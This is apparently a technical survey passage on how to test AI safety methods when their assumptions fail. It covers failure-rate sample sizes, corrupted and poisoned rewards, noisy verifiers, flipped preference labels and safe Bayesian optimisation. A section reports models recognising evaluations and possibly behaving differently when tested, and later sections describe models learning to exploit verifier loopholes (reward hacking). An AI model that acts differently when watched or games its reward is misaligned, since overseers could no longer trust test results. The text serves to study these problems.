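*Toy environments*, such as a small grid maze or a function the tester wrote, solve both problems. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the measure of harm is the share of unsafe trials. The optimiser may get only noisy readings of safety, but a tester who wrote the safety function can count the unsafe trials exactly. The tester also knows the size of the violation and can easily repeat the experiment thousands of times.

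However, a toy environment mostly contains the kinds of failure its designer thought of. A maze with 20 squares has few places where a wrong reward could lead an agent astray, so a method that works there may still fail with a large language model and real users. Benchmarks with labelled answers are a compromise. Doula and Mühlhäuser used only tasks with a fixed list of answers, which made coverage easy to compare across settings. Williams and colleagues used realistic conversations, but had to rely on another language model to decide which replies were bad. A tester can use a toy environment to find the shape of the degradation curve, then check two or three points on it in a realistic environment.

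### How many runs

A method can show no failures in testing and still have a meaningful failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

It is harder still to show that a method has broken a promise by a small amount. Let p₀ be the promised rate and p₁ the true one. Suppose that the tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is p₀, and an 80% chance of detecting the problem when it is p₁. The usual approximation gives

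n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a promise of 1%, this works out as follows.

| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 800 |
| 1.5% | about 2,800 |
| 1.2% | about 16,000 |
| 1.1% | about 63,000 |

Exact tests need somewhat larger samples at the top of the table, because failures come in whole numbers. When an assumption is only slightly broken, the true failure rate may be barely above the guaranteed rate, and an experiment of ordinary size will probably not detect the difference. Since such a result doesn't rule out a small excess, testers should report the smallest excess they could have detected.

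The theorem determines what counts as a run. For HC-RLHF, one run means training and testing a model on fresh data, so 800 runs would require 800 trained models, and testing one model on a thousand more prompts would not add a run. Training a model for every run is expensive, so it helps to record how far each model is from the safety threshold as well as which side it is on. Using the same random seeds at every violation size also reduces noise in the comparison.

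This kind of sampling will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. Skewing the sample towards dangerous situations and then correcting for the skew can help if the tester knows which situations are dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

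All these designs assume that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. That assumption is safe for a conformal threshold or a small maze-running program, but it may be false for a capable language model.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Models may not consider the question unless asked, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on how well models would recognize tests unprompted.

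Some models do question, unprompted, whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers recent results. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

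Suppose, for example, that a model fails 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 4% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 1.03%, while users will experience 3.85%. More test runs would make the tester's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate users experience.

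The bias could also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 provides little information about it. The report describes internal signs that recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little indication of how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

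Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns when it compares how often its model mentions testing in safety evaluations and in real traffic.

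More realistic tests seem to help. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled simulated deployments as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

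Deliberate violations often look strange, which can also distort the results. If a tester fills a model's instructions with contradictory feedback, the model may become more likely to recognise a test as the violation grows. If recognition makes it more careful, the degradation curve will look flatter than it should. Testers can check for this by measuring recognition at every violation size. They can also add a control that looks equally strange but leaves the assumption intact, such as contradictory feedback about a task the model isn't doing. If behaviour changes just as much in that control, the strangeness probably caused the change.

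## Learning from corrupted rewards

Methods for learning from corrupted rewards are convenient to test first outside their assumptions, because testers can try many of their theorems on small programs in toy environments. In the newest experiments, researchers train language models instead.

### One world, two reward functions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, formalised the problem as the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward for each state, here between 0 and 1. The corrupt version adds a function C that distorts the reward before the agent sees it. If the true reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent observes

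R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In a clean state, C_s does not change the reward. In a corrupt state, it can turn any true reward into any observed one. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it always observes a reward of 1 there. Everitt and colleagues also cite a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned a high score but lost every race.

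Errors like these don't average out as ordinary noise does, because the robot sees a reward of 1 every time it returns to the shower. The errors are also large. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed rewards are off by at most a small amount, but all their examples break that assumption, so they instead assumed that at most q states are corrupt. A tester can measure how far an environment violates this assumption by comparing the real number of corrupt states with q.

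### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without any limit on corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. The proof pairs an environment with its mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same things in both, so it behaves the same way. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

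Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them is half of that or more. With 100 steps, M = 90 and m = 10, an agent that earns 70 in the original has a regret of 20 there and 60 in the mirror. Its worst-case regret is smallest if it earns 50, which gives it a regret of 40 in both.

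Either the shower's reward or the reward for baking a cake may be false, and the robot cannot tell which from its observations.

A limit on corruption doesn't help every agent. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones has the same average regret. Both agents settle on a single state, which may be corrupt.

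### Choosing at random among good states

A *quantiliser*, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, chooses at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the state with the highest. In its simplest form, it visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its guarantee requires that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that, for every δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have a true reward of 0.9 or more.

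The bound takes three steps. Let N be the number of states with an observed reward of at least δ. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those pay nothing. The agent therefore picks a clean state with probability at least 1 − q/N and earns at least δ there, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/N)

If high rewards are plentiful, the proof takes N to be at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. This gives

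regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising δ makes the chosen states better but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states may form a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits regret to at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². When 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06.

Quantilising lowers the observed reward, though sometimes not by much. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantiliser could include many winning strategies by accepting a score about 20% lower.

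### When corruption exceeds the stated limit

Suppose the designers expect 1% of states to be corrupt and set δ = 0.9. The first column of bounds below comes from the formula above with this δ. The second comes from a more careful count, and the last shows the bound the formula would give if the designers had known the true share of corrupt states.

| Corrupt states | Bound at δ = 0.9 | Tighter bound at δ = 0.9 | Bound with the best δ |
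|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9% | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1 (no information) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 11% | none | none | 0.55 |

The tighter bound counts corrupt states with falsely high rewards in addition to the good states, not in place of them. If 10% of states are good and 5% are falsely attractive, the agent chooses among 15% of the states, and two thirds of those are good. Its regret is then at most 1 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.40.

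Corruption can also make a good state look bad. This does less damage than making a bad state look good, as long as some good states still look good. But once slightly more than 10% of states are corrupt, corruption can hide every state worth 0.9 or more and make one worthless state look excellent. The quantiliser then picks the worthless state every time, and its worst-case regret jumps from at most 0.55 to almost 1. The published formula doesn't show this jump, because it rises in a straight line and has already reached 1.

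Overestimating corruption is much less dangerous than underestimating it. If the designers expect 10% of states to be corrupt and set δ to 0.68, but only 1% are, the bound is 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the best δ.

### Outvoting the corrupt observers

Agents can do better if they can learn about a state without being in it, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Whether the information is corrupted then depends on where the robot receives it, so a broken sensor in the shower doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen.

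They prove that the agent can learn every true reward exactly if it can observe each state either from a state known to be clean or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so most are correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe each state only from that state, so the condition fails if any state might be corrupt.

With 21 observation points and q = 10, the agent makes no mistakes when up to 10 points are corrupt. If 11 are corrupt, they can outvote the other 10 if they all give the same false reward.

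Random corruption appears to do less damage. Suppose each state has its own 21 observers, every reward is 0 or 1, and each observer errs independently with the same probability. If that probability is 20%, the majority vote is wrong for about 0.1% of states. The share rises to 2.6% at an error probability of 30% and to 17% at 40%. If all states instead share the same 21 observers, and the corrupt ones misreport every reward, the majority vote becomes wrong for every state once 11 observers are corrupt.

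Independence is a strong assumption in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Everitt and colleagues intended their condition for faulty sensors. It is less natural for people, who may misjudge a situation in the same way wherever the agent asks them.

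### One corrupt tile and too few good ones

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps.

This setup already violates the theorem's assumptions. With one corrupt tile in 25, the recommended δ is 0.8, and the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.64. But that guarantee requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, and the grids had at most four.

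The quantiliser as defined would make the same choice at all three thresholds tested, because only the goals and the corrupt tile show a reward above 0.2. With one goal, it would pick the goal half the time and average about 0.45. The table compares these expected values with the reported ones.

| Goal tiles | Expected from the definition | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
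| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

With two or four goals, the quantiliser's results were close to the expected values and far better than those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward. Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and its average true reward never exceeded 0.031. But with one goal, the quantiliser's true reward fell sharply as δ rose, and the δ that the theorem recommends gave the worst result of the three values tested.

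Chance can't explain this. Observed reward differs from true reward only on the corrupt tile, where it is exactly 1 higher, so average observed reward minus average true reward is the share of time the agent spent on that tile. With one goal, that share was 46% at δ = 0.2, 81% at δ = 0.5 and 93% at δ = 0.8, whereas the agent as defined would average about 50% at every threshold.

The most likely explanation is that the program didn't match the quantiliser's definition. For instance, it may have applied the threshold to learned estimates of long-term value instead of to rewards. The experiment used a public software framework that Aslanides documents in *AIXIjs*, but the list of agents there doesn't include the quantiliser. Confirming the cause would require comparing the source code with the definition.

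In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues show only the grid with four goals, where all three thresholds work about equally well. But they warn that losses may be much larger when the assumptions fail, for example when high-reward states are scarce. The one-goal grid is an example, although the implementation gap makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from scarcity. According to the definition, scarcity alone should have reduced true reward only from 0.72 to 0.45.

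### Spiky errors and smooth ones

Another approach is to find the corrupt states and ignore their rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states. Formally, the true rewards of two states can't differ by more than the distance between the states, and every corrupt state must break this rule more than any clean state does.

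The detector scores each state by how badly it conflicts with the others, then works down from the worst, marking states as corrupt until it reaches one that has no conflict with the unmarked states. The agent replaces the reward of each marked state with the lowest value consistent with its unmarked neighbours. For example, if a neighbour one step away is worth 9, the marked state must be worth at least 8.

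Mancuso and colleagues' proof that the agent then learns an optimal policy also assumes that at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. They tested the method on a five-by-five grid where this was true, then on one where they deliberately made it false. Rewards rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal in the opposite corner, and the corrupt tiles showed a reward of 11. In the second grid, two of the corrupt tiles lay across the best route.

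The agent with the detector earned a true reward of 64 in both grids, the best possible. An agent that trusted the observed rewards went to a corrupt corner and earned 48. In the first grid, the detector agent needed 1.81 times as many episodes as an agent trained on the true rewards, and in the second it needed 2.08 times as many. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these data requirements are noisy, so the increase may not mean much.

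This was a mild violation. The proof needs the extra premise because the replacement value may be too low and lead the agent to avoid the best route. Here the replacement was exactly right, which is why Mancuso and colleagues expected good performance. Each corrupt tile on the route was next to a tile worth 9, so the agent gave it a value of 8, its true reward. (The diagram of the grid shows 6, but if that were correct, no route could earn more than 62.) A harder test would use a corrupt tile with a slightly higher true reward than its neighbours. If the tile were worth 9 and its neighbours 8, the replacement would be 7, and the agent might prefer a worse route.

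Breaking the "spiky" assumption itself would be harsher. Consider ten tiles in a row, where rewards may differ by at most 1 per step.

| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed, one spike | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Observed, smooth error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

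With the spike, tile 10 conflicts with four other tiles, which conflict only with it, so the detector marks tile 10 and stops. With the smooth error, no two tiles conflict, so the detector marks nothing. The agent then walks to tile 10 and earns 0 per step instead of 4. The detector catches one corrupt tile in the first case but misses five in the second. Its success depends on how steeply the error changes between neighbouring states, so the number of corrupt tiles is a poor measure of violation size here. A grader that gives slightly more credit for each extra sentence could easily produce a smooth error.

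### Defences that need to know the attacker's budget

Some methods assume that an attacker has changed the rewards on purpose, which is called *reward poisoning*. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a target policy. The attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy better than every alternative by a margin ε.

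Because the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, any alternative it had to make look worse ends up exactly ε worse than the target. The defence looks for such alternatives up to a maximum margin that the user supplies. It then works out which original rewards could have led to the poisoned ones and picks the policy that does best in the worst case across them.

If the user's maximum is at least the real margin ε, the defence does as well as if it had known ε exactly. If the maximum is even slightly too low, such as 0.099 when ε is 0.10, the search stops before it finds the trace, and the agent adopts the attacker's policy. Setting the maximum very high is harmless during an attack, but when nobody has attacked, it can make the agent abandon an optimal policy. An attacker who knows the maximum can also use a margin above it, but this requires changing the rewards more.

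Banihashem and colleagues also broke the assumption that the defender sees exactly the rewards the attacker chose. They added random noise to the rewards after the attack, which made it harder to find alternatives that were exactly ε worse. Performance dropped but stayed better than with no defence. Accepting alternatives that were approximately ε worse helped when there was noise but could reduce performance without noise.

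Other defences assume a limit on how many sources are dishonest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that pool their experience on a server, a known fraction α of which may send anything. Their method for estimating an average tolerates any α below one half, and its error bound grows gradually with α. Their theorem for agents that learn as they explore requires α to be at most about one third.

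Understating α can let dishonest agents dominate the average. Agents with more data get more weight, so a dishonest agent could gain influence by claiming to have a huge amount. To limit this, the server cuts the largest 2αm claims down to the size of the next largest. With 100 agents and α set to 5%, it cuts the ten largest claims, which is enough even for ten dishonest agents. With eleven, the next largest claim can also be dishonest, so cutting the others down to its size no longer limits their weight. The dishonest agents still can't move the average anywhere they like, because the server uses only the largest set of agents whose estimates are compatible with each other.

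### Language models and unreliable graders

Developers now train many language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. The verifier might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference, or run tests on code.

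Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates in one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

This is the difference between the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the share p of wrong answers changes during training at the rate

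dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, however slowly. When J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with artificial noise in its rewards.

The equation predicts a sudden failure at J = 0, but only after long training. The table shows the equation's solution under symmetric noise for a model that starts with half its answers correct, with η × t set to 50 or 1,000.

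| J | Accuracy after shorter training | Accuracy after 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 62% | 97% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.02 | 38% | 3% |
| −0.1 | 13% | 0.5% |

The decline looks gradual after the shorter training but is close to a jump after the longer training. This also explains why noise can reduce the final score in a real experiment even though in theory it only slows learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, models in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards but 14.6 to 16.0 with J = 0.3. The score was lower when more of the errors were false positives, a difference that J alone doesn't capture.

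Other models have tolerated a lot of random noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% reversed rewards, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. So a violation small enough for one model to tolerate may still ruin another.

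### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors in the reward are easier to handle than systematic ones. In another experiment from the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", only 0.6% of answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", 64.3% were correct. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained from it.

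The error rate measured before training can be almost useless as a measure of how far a method's assumptions are violated. If a verifier wrongly rewards answers that contain "python", it makes few mistakes while the model rarely writes the word. Training then makes the word more common, and the error rate rises.

The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases as answers. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. An average over the ten runs would describe none of them well, so testers should report individual runs.

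On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J = 0.50. Both values are far above zero, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that a model would learn from either verifier. The equation can't predict whether the model will find an answer that the second verifier always accepts.

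J can also fall as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it also rejected more than 17% of the strong model's correct answers, J would be negative.

False positives can inflate a model's training reward without making the model worse. In one case, incomplete tests for code raised a model's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its score on separate problems by only 0.2.

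### Flipped preferences

Developers also train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the model directly to favour the marked answers. If some labels are the wrong way round, a variant called robust DPO can correct for them, provided that the developer supplies the flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

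[(1 − ε) × L(recorded order) − ε × L(swapped order)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary DPO loss, a penalty that training is meant to reduce. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information.

If the correction assumes a flip rate of ε but the real rate is f, it leaves an average weight of (1 − ε − f)/(1 − 2ε) on the right order and (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε) on the wrong one. With ε = 0.2 and f = 0.3, these are 0.83 and 0.17, as if 17% of labels were still flipped. Understating the rate therefore does limited damage. Overstating it makes the weight on the wrong order negative, for example −0.17 with ε = 0.2 and f = 0.1. For pairs on which more than 87.5% of people agree, the loss in this example falls without limit as the model becomes more confident, so training has no natural stopping point.

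The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a flip depend on the prompt and the answers. Suppose people mislabel 40% of difficult pairs and 5% of easy ones, for an average of 10%. Setting ε to 0.1 has the same effect on the difficult pairs as leaving 37.5% of their labels flipped, and it overcorrects the easy ones.

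Recent methods try to find the flipped labels individually. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped 10% to 30% of labels and compared each trained model with one that ordinary DPO had trained on unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%. The new method's win rates were 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% as flips increased. A method that only undid the flips would win about 50% of the time, so some of the new method's advantage probably comes from something else. Its win rate with no injected flips would show how large that part is.

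The unflipped labels may not be clean either. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which also estimates each label's chance of being flipped, compared 8,000 supposedly clean labels with the output of a separate reward model and found that they disagreed on 22.9% of pairs. Some of those disagreements must be errors by the reward model. But if 10% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would leave 26% wrong, and a method given 20% as "the true flip rate" would be using too low a figure.

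## Safe exploration with wrong bounds and models

A program that learns from wrong rewards in a simulation can recover from a bad attempt, but a robot testing controller settings on real hardware may break on the first bad one. Safe exploration methods are meant to prevent this, and their proofs depend on something the user supplies in advance, such as a model of the environment or a limit on how sharply safety can change between settings.

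### How SafeOpt picks its next trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt. Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), which must not fall below a threshold h, and each trial gives a noisy reading of the score. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe.
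2. SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings it has tried and grows with distance from them.
3. It draws a band around the estimate, μ(x) ± βσ(x).
4. It counts a new setting as safe only if the bottom of the band there is at least h. (The original version also uses a limit on the function's slope at this step.)
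5. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain one. Then it returns to step 2.

In the original method, one function measures both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses separate functions for the two and tunes a real quadrotor. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) write in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* that it is still common to restrict trials to regions that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe.

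The guarantee holds if the band contains the true function everywhere, so everything depends on the multiplier β. Zhang and colleagues give it as

β = B + 4s√(I + 1 − ln δ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, I measures how much the trials could reveal about the function, δ is the allowed chance of any unsafe trial, and B is the user's upper limit on the function's norm. Without noise, the second term is zero and β equals B. With s = 0.1, I = 3 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1.2, so a B of 10 gives a β of about 11.2.

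### What the norm measures

The norm is defined on a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), a family of functions made by adding up bumps of one fixed shape, called the kernel. It depends on both the number of bumps and their heights. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Nine bumps of height 1, placed far apart, also have a norm of 3, because the norm is then the square root of the sum of the squared heights, but their function never rises much above 1. An optimiser that had explored only four of the nine would have data that fit a function with a norm of 2.

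A small noise-free example shows how B controls exploration. Suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings, the threshold is 0, and the first trial scores 2. The bottom of the band stays at or above 0 up to a distance of √ln(1 + 4/B²) from that trial's setting.

| Assumed norm B | Farthest setting allowed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

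If the true norm is 10 and the user enters a bound B of 2.5, SafeOpt may step 3.5 times as far as it should, to a setting where the score could be as low as −4.6. If the user enters 20, the allowed distance halves. SafeOpt chooses from a grid of settings, so if the grid points were 0.15 apart, it would then never leave its starting point.

### Ten thousand runs with the wrong norm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On safety in safe Bayesian optimization* that programs for SafeOpt and its variants usually set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4 instead of calculating it, and that this voids the guarantee. They measured the consequences on artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. Under the guarantee, at most 1% of runs should include any unsafe trial.

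On one function, they ran each version 10,000 times with fresh noise. With the correct norm, no run was unsafe, which by the 3/n rule puts the true failure rate below about 0.03%. But 1,338 runs were unsafe with the norm wrongly set to 2.5, and 2,862 were unsafe with the shortcut of β = 2. The theorem's guarantee was very conservative for this function, but a norm four times too small was still enough to eliminate the safety margin.

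They then repeated the comparison on 100 functions, with 20 trials in each run. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative. Final performance is how far the score of the final chosen setting is from the safety threshold towards the best possible score.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average function | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
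| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The rates on the single function match those of the worst of 100 functions, so they are not typical. Averaged over all 100, a norm of 2.5 made only 0.86% of runs unsafe, below the promised 1%. But SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer with one robot has only one function. A tester who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee still held despite a fourfold error in the norm.

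Another of their experiments shows the same unevenness. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 data sets and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. The band failed for an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had the same 27% chance of failure, the standard deviation would be only about 45. The measured value is close to the maximum possible with this average, about 4,450, which would occur if the band always failed for 27% of the functions and never failed for the rest. The shortcut must therefore have worked nearly every time for most functions and failed nearly every time for a minority, and the engineer can't tell in advance which group a new function belongs to.

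A band that misses the function somewhere causes an unsafe trial only if the function lies below the band at a setting that SafeOpt then tries. This is probably part of why only 4% of runs were unsafe, even though the shortcut's band failed for 27% of data sets.

The results for getting started and for final performance show why people use the shortcut. Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt never got started in 30% of runs, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%. Setting the norm too low gave better final performance than setting it correctly. An engineer who adjusts B until the optimiser works well will therefore tend to choose a value that is too small, and will usually see nothing go wrong. Narrowing the band without changing B could reduce this temptation. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) tries to do this for Gaussian noise.

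### Plotting violations against the norm

Zhang and colleagues built a safety function with a norm of 1.69, removed the noise, and systematically varied the assumed norm. They plotted the share of unsafe trials against the ratio of assumed to true norm. With the right kernel, there were no unsafe trials at ratios of 1 or more, as the theorem guarantees. At ratios below 1, the share exceeded 10%.

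This result is worse than the 0.86% of unsafe runs that Fiedler and colleagues found at a ratio of 0.25, even though a single bad trial makes a run count as unsafe. The functions, noise and safety rules differed, so the ratio alone doesn't predict the harm. The two results also don't establish that safety fails suddenly at a ratio of 1. In the example with a first score of 2, the allowed distance grows smoothly as B falls. Whether the longer step does harm depends on how soon the function drops below the threshold.

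The norm is also meaningful only for a given kernel. When Zhang and colleagues used bumps three times too wide, SafeOpt's safety guarantee failed even where B was at least the norm under the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues tried bumps four times too wide. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. An average can't be higher than its maximum, so one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else, but both are far above 1%. Bumps of the wrong shape but the right width made almost no difference to performance. Tests of SafeOpt should therefore vary the kernel's width as well as B.

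Noise can hide the effect of a wrong kernel. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the wrong kernel and increased the noise in the safety readings. Once the noise was large enough, SafeOpt met its safety target again, because noise widens the band and makes the method more cautious. A tester who broke the kernel and noise assumptions together might conclude that neither mattered.

### Using a limit on slope

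LoSBO replaces the norm with two other limits. L is the steepest slope the function can have, known as a *Lipschitz bound*, and E is the largest possible error in a reading. After a reading y, a setting at distance d counts as safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

If both limits are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable, because the true score at the tried setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d on the way to the new one. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe setting to try next, but a bad kernel or multiplier may waste trials and can no longer make them unsafe.

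In the table, LoSBO gets started more often than any version of SafeOpt, performs better and has no unsafe runs. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, and they set E to twice the largest noise. The experiment shows that LoSBO explores well when its assumptions hold with a margin. It doesn't test a wrong slope limit, the violation that matters most for this method.

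Suppose a noise-free trial scores 2, the threshold is 0, and the user sets L to 1, so that LoSBO may step a distance of 2. If the true slope can reach 1.1, the score at the far end could be −0.2, and if it can reach 1.5, the score could be −1. The worst shortfall grows in proportion to the error in L, so harm increases gradually if it is measured by how far scores fall below the threshold, though the number of unsafe trials could still jump.

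The noise limit E can also fail, because Gaussian noise has no largest value. If the user sets E to three standard deviations, there is about a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E.

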